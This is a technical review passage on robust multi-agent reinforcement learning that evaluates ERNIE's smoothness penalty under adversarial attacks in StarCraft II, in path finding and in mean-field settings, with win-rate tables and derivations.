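*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested ERNIE on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit is an agent with a limited field of view, and the team wins by destroying all enemy units. The learning team had between three and ten units across the six scenarios. The main base algorithm was QMIX, which learns action values for each unit and combines them into a value for the team.

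The attacks changed the units' actions rather than their observations. The random attack picks steps, units and actions by chance. EGA uses a varied set of trained attackers that each force a unit to take its lowest-valued action at a critical moment. The Wolfpack attack targets one unit and then, for the next three steps, the units that respond most strongly to that first attack. All three attacks affected only four or eight steps per battle.

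The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the six scenarios. RARL trains against one learned attacker, RAP against a population of them, ROMANCE against EGA, and WALL against Wolfpack.

| Training method | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX alone | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| Random action attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
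| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

ERNIE raised QMIX's average win rate by 4 to 11 percentage points under attack and did not lower it when there was no attack. But it was the weakest defence against EGA and Wolfpack, and training with random wrong actions worked better against all three attacks. ERNIE also did worse than plain QMIX in some scenarios. In a battle between two teams of three marines, it won 60.4 per cent of games under EGA, compared with 66.5 per cent for plain QMIX.

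The benefit depended strongly on the base algorithm. With QPLEX, a more flexible way of combining unit values, ERNIE raised the win rate from 62.3 to 83.1 per cent under random attacks, from 57.2 to 74.2 under EGA and from 33.1 to 53.3 under Wolfpack. With VDN, which just adds the unit values, ERNIE raised the win rate by about three points under the first two attacks and lowered it by one under Wolfpack.

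These tests are a poor match for ERNIE's main penalty. When a unit makes a wrong move, its teammates receive accurate observations of a situation that really has changed, and their best response may be an abrupt change of plan. Lee and colleagues describe units trained with WALL moving in to protect an attacked teammate, which a penalty on sharp responses could discourage. ERNIE-A addresses wrong actions more directly, but it is unclear whether their tests included it. They describe ERNIE as regularising both observations and actions, but their formula covers only observations.

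The comparison also favours WALL because it was trained against the same kind of attack that produced the most striking results. Lee and colleagues ran ERNIE's official code with its developers' methods and parameters, but the developers had not tested ERNIE on StarCraft or with QMIX. Better settings for these tasks might have improved ERNIE's results.

### StarCraft battles under observation attacks

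*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same research group, includes attacks closer to ERNIE's purpose. At each step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is used to attack one randomly chosen unit, changing each of its inputs by 0.1 in the direction that most quickly lowers the value of its chosen action. The attack uses a single gradient step, so it is stronger than random noise but weaker than the learned adversaries in the single-agent studies.

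The table gives win rates in per cent under this attack for three scenarios. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while zealots fight at close range.

| Training method | Three marines a side | Three stalkers against three zealots | Two stalkers and three zealots a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX alone | 76.3 | 67.8 | 58.3 |
| ERNIE | 85.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Gaussian observation noise | 86.0 | 78.0 | 89.3 |
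| ATLA | 86.3 | 92.0 | 89.7 |
| FGSM attacks | 96.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 |

ERNIE improved on plain QMIX by 7 to 16 points, but training on observations with Gaussian noise did at least as well in all three scenarios. The argument for worst-case perturbations implies the opposite. One possible reason is that the noise's standard deviation of 0.1 matched the size of the attack's change to each input, while ERNIE's radius may not have. Another is that agents trained on noisy observations learn from the rewards their actions earn under that noise, whereas ERNIE's penalty only discourages changes in output when observations are perturbed.

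ERNIE's win rates also varied more between training runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 points, compared with 1 to 3 for training with Gaussian noise. Its lead over QMIX in the first two scenarios is therefore uncertain. The agents trained on FGSM attacks had an advantage because the test used the same kind of attack.

Lee and colleagues also designed an attack that breaks cooperation. It splits the team into two groups, zeroes each group's observations of the other, and sometimes replaces a unit's action with one only weakly related to the other group's actions. ERNIE won only 4 to 7 per cent of these battles, and most other defences did little better. Agents trained against this attack won 78 to 92 per cent. Removing a teammate from an observation can be a far larger change than a small perturbation radius allows, so smoothness near the true observation offers little protection.

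### Path finding with a staged penalty

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* combines a worst-case penalty with several other techniques. Four robots must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid within 64 steps. Each sees a five-by-five window showing obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal, and all four share one policy network.

Each input is 0 or 1 before the attack, which can change it by at most $\varepsilon$ within that range. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an empty cell can read 0.2 but can't look like a complete obstacle. Even so, plain PPO's success rate, the share of robots that reach their goals, fell from 95.8 per cent to 2.5 per cent in the worst of 21 attack settings. With 30 episodes per setting, 2.5 per cent is 3 robots out of 120.

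The defence, Adv-PPO, starts from the plain policy and changes the training loss in three ways:

1. **Attacked inputs.** For 30 per cent of each batch, the policy learns from perturbed observations. The attacks target a frozen copy of the plain policy, because attacks on the current policy made its action choices almost deterministic within a few iterations, which stopped exploration.
2. **A worst-case penalty.** Five gradient steps search for the perturbation of up to 0.15 that most changes the policy's output, measured by KL divergence. The output at the true observation stays fixed, as in virtual adversarial training.
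3. **A random penalty.** The same divergence is penalised under uniform noise of up to 0.08, which needs only one extra pass through the network.

The weight of the worst-case penalty is zero for the first 5 per cent of training, rises to 0.8 over the next 15 per cent and then stays there. The final policy is the version that does best under attack on separate validation episodes. Choosing by clean success usually gave an earlier and more fragile version.

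A second stage adds MACER, a method based on the same idea as the certificates from random noise. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an observation and calculates

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common action and the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than $R$ can change the most common action under noise. Training penalises any shortfall below 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and only two likely actions, the top one must have a probability of about 0.98 to avoid the penalty. The printed loss estimates these probabilities by counting actions in four noisy samples, but a count has no useful gradient, so the code presumably uses the network's probabilities instead.

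The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Clean | Average under attack | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER during training | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER afterwards | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

The last row comes from training a new network to copy the finished Adv-PPO policy while making $R$ large. This network had the largest average $R$ of any method, 0.207 compared with 0.141 when MACER was part of reinforcement learning, but it failed at the task. Its own actions led it to states the original policy had never visited, where it had no examples to copy, and a large certified radius did not help when the action was wrong.

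MACER also needed a small weight. Weights of 0.30 or more stopped exploration, so the final version used 0.05 and a larger bonus for varied actions. That version also trained for another 50,000 steps and used attacked inputs for 40 per cent of each batch. The study has no control that makes these changes without MACER, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 59.2 to 77.5 per cent is due to MACER. It is also unclear how much the worst-case penalty contributes to Adv-PPO, because the study does not remove Adv-PPO's three components one at a time. The PPO and Adv-PPO results each come from one training run, while the MACER result averages three fine-tuning runs that all started from the same policy.

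A further test repeated a ten-step gradient attack from five random starts and kept the lowest success rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, plain PPO succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 for Adv-PPO and 82.5 for MACER. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the rates were 42.5, 68.3 and 75.8 per cent. The ranking held, but *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* attributes plain PPO's 2.5 per cent success rate to a single gradient step at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which should be a weaker attack. Either the longer search worked poorly on these inputs, or the action changes it found did less harm to the team. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best defence led plain PPO by 10 points under the longer search, compared with 75 points in the worst of the 21 settings.

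## Scaling to many agents with mean-field approximations

A central critic takes the states and actions of all the agents as input, so the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of agents $N$. If each agent can be in one of five places, three agents have 125 joint positions and thirty have about $9\times10^{20}$, before counting their actions. A neural network does not need a table entry for each input, but it sees only a tiny share of them in training. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) add that every agent tries random actions while it learns, and a central critic must learn despite the combined noise from all of them.

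If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each place matters, so thirty agents have 46,376 distinct configurations instead of $9\times10^{20}$. Mean-field methods use this symmetry to model each agent as interacting with the population's distribution or average instead of with every other agent individually.

### The mean-field action-value function

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume permutation invariance. If any two agents swap both their states and their actions, the team's reward stays the same, and so do the transition probabilities once the two agents' next states are also swapped. The value to one agent then depends only on its own state and on how the others are distributed over the possible states. This holds exactly, even for a team of three.

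Yang and colleagues simplify the actions instead. They write each action as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere, so the average action $\bar a_j$ of agent $j$'s neighbours lists the share of neighbours that chose each action. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that agent $j$'s action value is the average of a pairwise term $u(a_k)$ over its $N_j$ neighbours. For a given state and a given action of agent $j$, this term depends only on the action of neighbour $k$.
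2. Write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation, $a_k=\bar a_j+\Delta_k$.
3. Expand each pairwise term around $\bar a_j$. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations add up to zero, which leaves
$$Q_j(s,\mathbf a)=u(\bar a_j)+\frac{1}{2N_j}\sum_k \Delta_k^\top H_k\,\Delta_k,$$
where $H_k$ contains second derivatives of the pairwise term.
4. Drop the last term. The action value then depends only on the state, agent $j$'s own action and the average action.

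If the gradient of the pairwise term has Lipschitz constant $M$, the dropped term is at most $M$ in size. This bound does not depend on the number of neighbours, and the error need not shrink as that number grows. Suppose each neighbour takes a numerical action $a_k$ and contributes $-a_k^2$. If half the neighbours choose −1 and half choose 1, their average contribution is −1, but the contribution at the average action is 0, so the error is 1 for any even number of neighbours.

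If the set of actions is finite, the last step need not introduce any error. Each pairwise term can be a linear function of the neighbour's action vector, so $H_k$ is zero and the average action gives the exact value. The critical assumption is the first one, that every neighbour affects agent $j$ through the same pairwise function. A traffic light with one neighbour upstream and one downstream violates it. When one neighbour is green and the other red, the average action is the same whichever one is green, but the queue grows much faster if it is the upstream light.

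ERNIE's mean-field version combines both simplifications:

$$Q_j(\mathbf s,\mathbf a)\approx Q(s_j,\,d_s,\,a_j,\,\bar a_j),$$

where $d_s$ is the distribution of states over the population. The two parts come from different lines of research. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, distinguishes methods that average the other agents' actions from mean-field games, in which each agent faces a decision process that changes over time with the population's distribution.

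Keeping the state distribution and the average action separately loses the information about which states go with which actions. Suppose half of a group of drones fly high and half fly low, and one of these halves climbs while the other descends. The two halves move apart if the high drones climb and towards each other if the high drones descend, but $d_s$ and $\bar a_j$ are the same in both cases.

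### How the error depends on the number of agents

Many methods also plan for an infinite population and then apply the result to a finite one. If each agent is in a certain state independently with probability $p$, the share of agents in that state varies around $p$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=0.5$, this is 0.29 with three agents, 0.09 with thirty and 0.016 with a thousand. Making this error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many agents. The estimate assumes independence, so it does not apply when, for example, all drivers avoid the same flooded road, because their choices do not average out.

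Li and colleagues prove a related result for a mean-field version of PPO. With $N$ agents, the average squared error of the learned value function has a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. After $K$ rounds of training, the best policy so far is within a constant times $1/\sqrt K$ of the optimum, provided the networks are wide enough and $N$ grows at least as fast as $K^3$. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds and 64 times as many agents. The theorem treats the agents' states as independent samples from the population, so more agents improve the estimate of the population instead of making the problem harder.

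Yang and colleagues tested up to 1,000 agents on a task in which each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9. The team's reward depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x)=x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

All methods did well with 100 agents, but only the two mean-field methods learned anything with 500 or 1,000. The target stayed the same, though, which made the smallest test very easy. A hundred agents choosing at random reach a total of about 450, very close to the best value of 445. A thousand reach about 4,500, where the reward is almost zero and gives the agents little to learn from. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more agents from that of a much worse starting point. In a simulated battle between two armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning also beat Q-learning without the average action, and the methods ranked the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

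### ERNIE's penalty on the population distribution

Bukharin and colleagues extend the smoothness penalty by perturbing the population's distribution in place of one agent's observation. They measure the size of the perturbation by the Wasserstein distance. A transport plan $\Gamma(x,y)$ specifies how much probability mass moves from state $x$ to state $y$ to turn one distribution into the other, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

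$$W_q(d,d')=\Big(\min_\Gamma \sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,|x-y|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$, the usual choice, this is the average distance that the mass moves. The penalty is

$$R_W(s;\theta)=\max_{W(d_s',\,d_s)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_a\big(Q_\theta(s,d_s',a)-Q_\theta(s,d_s,a)\big)^2.$$

The agent's own state $s$ stays exact, and Bukharin and colleagues leave the average action out of the penalty for simplicity.

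Searching only among distributions within $\varepsilon$ is difficult, so their practical version drops the limit and charges for distance:

$$\max_{d_s'}\;\sum_a\big(Q_\theta(s,d_s',a)-Q_\theta(s,d_s,a)\big)^2-\lambda_W\,W(d_s',d_s).$$

This is not equivalent to the original problem. Suppose there is one action and $Q$ changes by 2 for each unit of distance $w$ that the distribution moves. With $\lambda_W=1$ the objective is $4w^2-w$, which is negative between $w=0$ and $w=0.25$ and then rises without limit. A gradient search that starts below $w=0.125$ returns to the true distribution, and one that starts above it keeps moving away. The squared change eventually exceeds the penalty for any $\lambda_W$, so adjusting $\lambda_W$ cannot make the search stop at a chosen $\varepsilon$. The search can stop at an intermediate distance only where $Q$ levels off. It also needs a random start, as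 with a single agent, but here it fails even if it starts near the true distribution rather than exactly at it.

To compute the distance, Bukharin and colleagues use IPOT, an algorithm that Xie and colleagues published in 2020. IPOT stores the transport plan as a table and improves it in rounds. In each round, it searches for a plan that has a low transport cost and is close to the previous plan in KL divergence, which makes it a proximal method. It does this by multiplying each entry of the table by $e^{-|x-y|/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the step size, and then rescaling the rows and columns to match the two distributions. One pass of rescaling per round is usually enough.

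Suppose two places are one metre apart, with half the agents in each. In the perturbed distribution the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so a tenth of the mass has to move one metre and the distance is 0.1. With $\beta=1$ and complete rescaling, IPOT starts from a plan with a transport cost of 0.5, and the next four rounds reduce the cost to 0.28, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.10. The older Sinkhorn method solves only one such problem, so with the same $\beta$ it would give 0.28.

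If every agent is a separate point, the table has $N^2$ entries, which is 900 for thirty agents and a million for a thousand. Grouping agents into a fixed set of places keeps the table the same size however many agents there are.

### What the Wasserstein ball contains

For $N$ agents with equal weight, moving each agent from its true state to its misread state is one possible transport plan. If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the average error is at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the Wasserstein distance with $q=1$. The ball therefore includes every case in which each agent's error is at most $\varepsilon$.

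But the ball limits only the average error, so with thirty agents it also allows a perturbation that moves one agent by $30\varepsilon$ and leaves the other 29 in place. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 centimetres, one robot can appear three metres from its true position. The ball even allows perturbations that split an agent's weight and move a tenth of it by $300\varepsilon$, which no sensor error could produce.

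The extra cases can greatly change the penalty. Suppose thirty robots wait 30 centimetres outside a loading bay, and the critic's value depends on the share of robots inside it. If each reading is wrong by at most 10 centimetres, no robot can appear to be inside. Within the Wasserstein ball, ten robots can appear to be 30 centimetres further forward, so a third of the team seems to be in the bay. Training then makes the critic less sensitive to a change that bounded sensor noise cannot cause. This may be useful if the main danger is a few sensors failing completely, but otherwise it removes information the agents need.

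A larger $q$ penalises long moves more heavily. One agent in thirty can move at most $30^{1/q}\varepsilon$, which is $5.5\varepsilon$ for $q=2$ and $1.4\varepsilon$ for $q=10$. In the limit $q\to\infty$, the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance is the smallest $c$ for which some plan moves no mass further than $c$. Among distributions of $N$ equally weighted agents, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains exactly those produced by misreading each agent's state by at most $\varepsilon$. This version is easier to compute, because projected gradient ascent can shift each agent's state in the critic's input by up to $\varepsilon$ without solving a transport problem.

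### Tests of mean-field ERNIE

Bukharin and colleagues tested the penalty on cooperative navigation, where $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks. For each landmark, the team loses reward equal to the distance to the nearest agent. They used a mean-field version of MADDPG as the base algorithm, following Li and colleagues' implementation, and trained for 10,000 episodes. Bukharin and colleagues list settings for 3, 6, 15 and 30 agents but plot results for only three team sizes, averaged over five runs.

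In the reported results, ERNIE earned more reward than the baseline and lost reward more slowly as observation noise grew. They appear only as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify precisely. M3DDPG was the only other robust method in the comparison. The experiments did not include ERNIE's ordinary per-agent penalty, so they don't show whether perturbing the population has any advantage over it. They also did not test the method with one badly wrong sensor, the kind of error that distinguishes the Wasserstein ball from bounded noise on each agent.

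It is also unclear how the penalty makes the agents' actions more robust. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the critic averages over agents, while the actors are ordinary networks. MADDPG uses the critic only in training, so noise at test time reaches only the actors. The penalty can therefore help only by changing what the actors learn, whereas the ordinary ERNIE penalty directly smooths their response to noise.

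These results don't show how the method performs with thousands of agents. Three agents are too few to treat as a population, and with thirty, the random variation in the population's distribution is still nearly six times as large as with a thousand. Larger tests were feasible, since Li and colleagues trained up to 200 agents on the same task without a robustness penalty.

### A penalty on each agent's actions

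Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, use a mean-field critic but apply the penalty to the policies. Their method is an earlier version of the robust mean-field actor-critic that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each actor receives a state and its neighbours' average action, and the search perturbs only the state. If $z$ is the most probable action at the true state, the penalty is

$$\max_{\hat s}\,\big[-\log\pi(z\,|\,\hat s,\bar a)\big].$$

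This is the cross-entropy between the perturbed policy and a policy that always chooses $z$, so it also penalises randomness. A policy that gives its two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at every state does not react to noise, so its KL penalty is zero, but its cross-entropy penalty is 0.51. However, the gradient of the cross-entropy is usually not zero at the true state, so the search can start there without random noise.

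Zhou and Liu first train without the penalty until performance is stable. They then raise the penalty weight from zero to its maximum three times, dropping it back to zero in between, so that the agents can keep finding new behaviour. The perturbation radius stays fixed.

The experiments tested the method in battles between two armies of 64 agents. A ten-step gradient attack could change each input by up to 0.075, while the opponents always had exact observations. The table gives win rates in per cent over 50 battles. SA-MFAC uses the schedule of Zhang and colleagues, with a constant weight and a growing radius.

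| Agents under attack | No defence | SA-MFAC | RoMFAC, one rise | RoMFAC, three rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 52 | 52 | 100 |
| 16 | 24 | 36 | 54 | 86 |
| 32 | 0 | 34 | 46 | 88 |
| 64 | 0 | 24 | 26 | 90 |

The full method was far ahead, even without an attack. Much of its lead over the version with one rise of the radius may come from longer training, since each rise adds training rounds. Longer training alone does not explain the full method's results, because SA-MFAC with three rises won only 30 per cent of battles without an attack and 24 per cent with all 64 agents under attack. In a second task, 32 predators hunted 64 prey. With every predator under attack, the average reward was 3,714 for the full method, 3,015 for SA-MFAC and 1,089 without a defence.

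These results provide stronger evidence for robustness in a large team than the mean-field ERNIE tests do, because they involve more agents and a deliberate attack. But the attack closely resembles the search used in training, and it does not perturb the average action.

The theory in *RoMFAC* is less convincing. Zhou and Liu extend the SA-MDP bound on lost reward to games with several agents, but their constant omits the same factor as the original. They also argue that the worst perturbation must be unique because the value under attack is unique. That does not follow, since two different perturbations, such as an overcount and an undercount of a queue, can do equal harm.

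### Errors in the model and in shared noise

Two papers from June 2026 instead protect large populations against errors in the designer's model of the world. Their agents observe states exactly.

In *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, Wang (2026) gives each agent its own reward and allows a set of possible transition models. A robust equilibrium consists of a policy, a population distribution and a model. The policy has the best worst-case return for that population, the model is the worst one for that policy, and together they keep the population distribution constant. Wang proves that such an equilibrium exists for finite state and action spaces under standard continuity conditions.

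The mean-field equilibrium may be a poor approximation for a finite team, however large. In the mean-field game, the population's distribution stays fixed while the worst model is chosen. In a finite game, the worst model for one player can also change how the other $N-1$ players move, in ways that lower that player's return. Wang constructs a game in which one player can gain at least a fixed amount by leaving the equilibrium policy, whatever the value of $N$.

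An extra assumption restores the approximation. It requires the difference between what a player faces in the finite game and in the mean-field game to be at most $C(1+t)/\sqrt N$ at step $t$. The most a player can gain by changing policy is then

$$\frac{2\,(2\max|r|+L_r)\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N},$$

where $L_r$ measures how strongly the reward depends on the population. If $C$, $L_r$ and the largest reward are all 1, the bound at $\gamma=0.9$ is $600/\sqrt N$. No player could gain more than 20 in any case, so the bound is informative only for more than 900 agents. At $\gamma=0.99$ it takes more than 90,000. In Wang's small simulations, in which agents move around a ring and try to avoid crowds, the possible gain did shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

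*Robust Q-Learning for Mean-Field Control Under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) studies cooperating agents. Common noise is randomness that affects all agents at once, such as a rise in traffic demand across a city. It does not average out as the population grows, and designers have to estimate its distribution from limited data. Laurière and colleagues therefore maximise the return under the worst noise distribution within a Wasserstein distance $m$ of the estimate. Their value function uses the joint distribution of states and actions, so it can distinguish the two drone formations that ERNIE's separate averages cannot.

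They also replace the limit on distance by a charge, but here the two problems are equivalent. Let $\hat p$ be the estimated noise distribution and $f(x)$ the value that follows when the noise is $x$. Then

$$\min_{W_q(p,\hat p)\le m}\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[f(x)]=\max_{c\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_y\big(f(y)+c\,|x-y|^q\big)\Big]-c\,m^q\Big\}.$$

A search over a set of distributions reduces to a search for one number, the charge $c$, because the expected value is linear in the distribution $p$. This equivalence does not hold for ERNIE because it maximises a squared change instead.

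To store the value function in a table, Laurière and colleagues round each population distribution to a point on a grid. The table's size then depends on the number of states instead of the number of agents. If each state's share of the population is rounded to a tenth, there are 1,001 possible distributions over five states and 92,378 over ten. In tests on models of financial risk and epidemics, a moderate $m$ could improve performance when the real noise differed from the estimate.

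The convergence theorem requires $\gamma<1/(2C_F)$, where $C_F$ measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one. If an agent can stay where it is, $C_F$ is at least 1, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.5. The guarantee then covers only agents that plan at most about two steps ahead.
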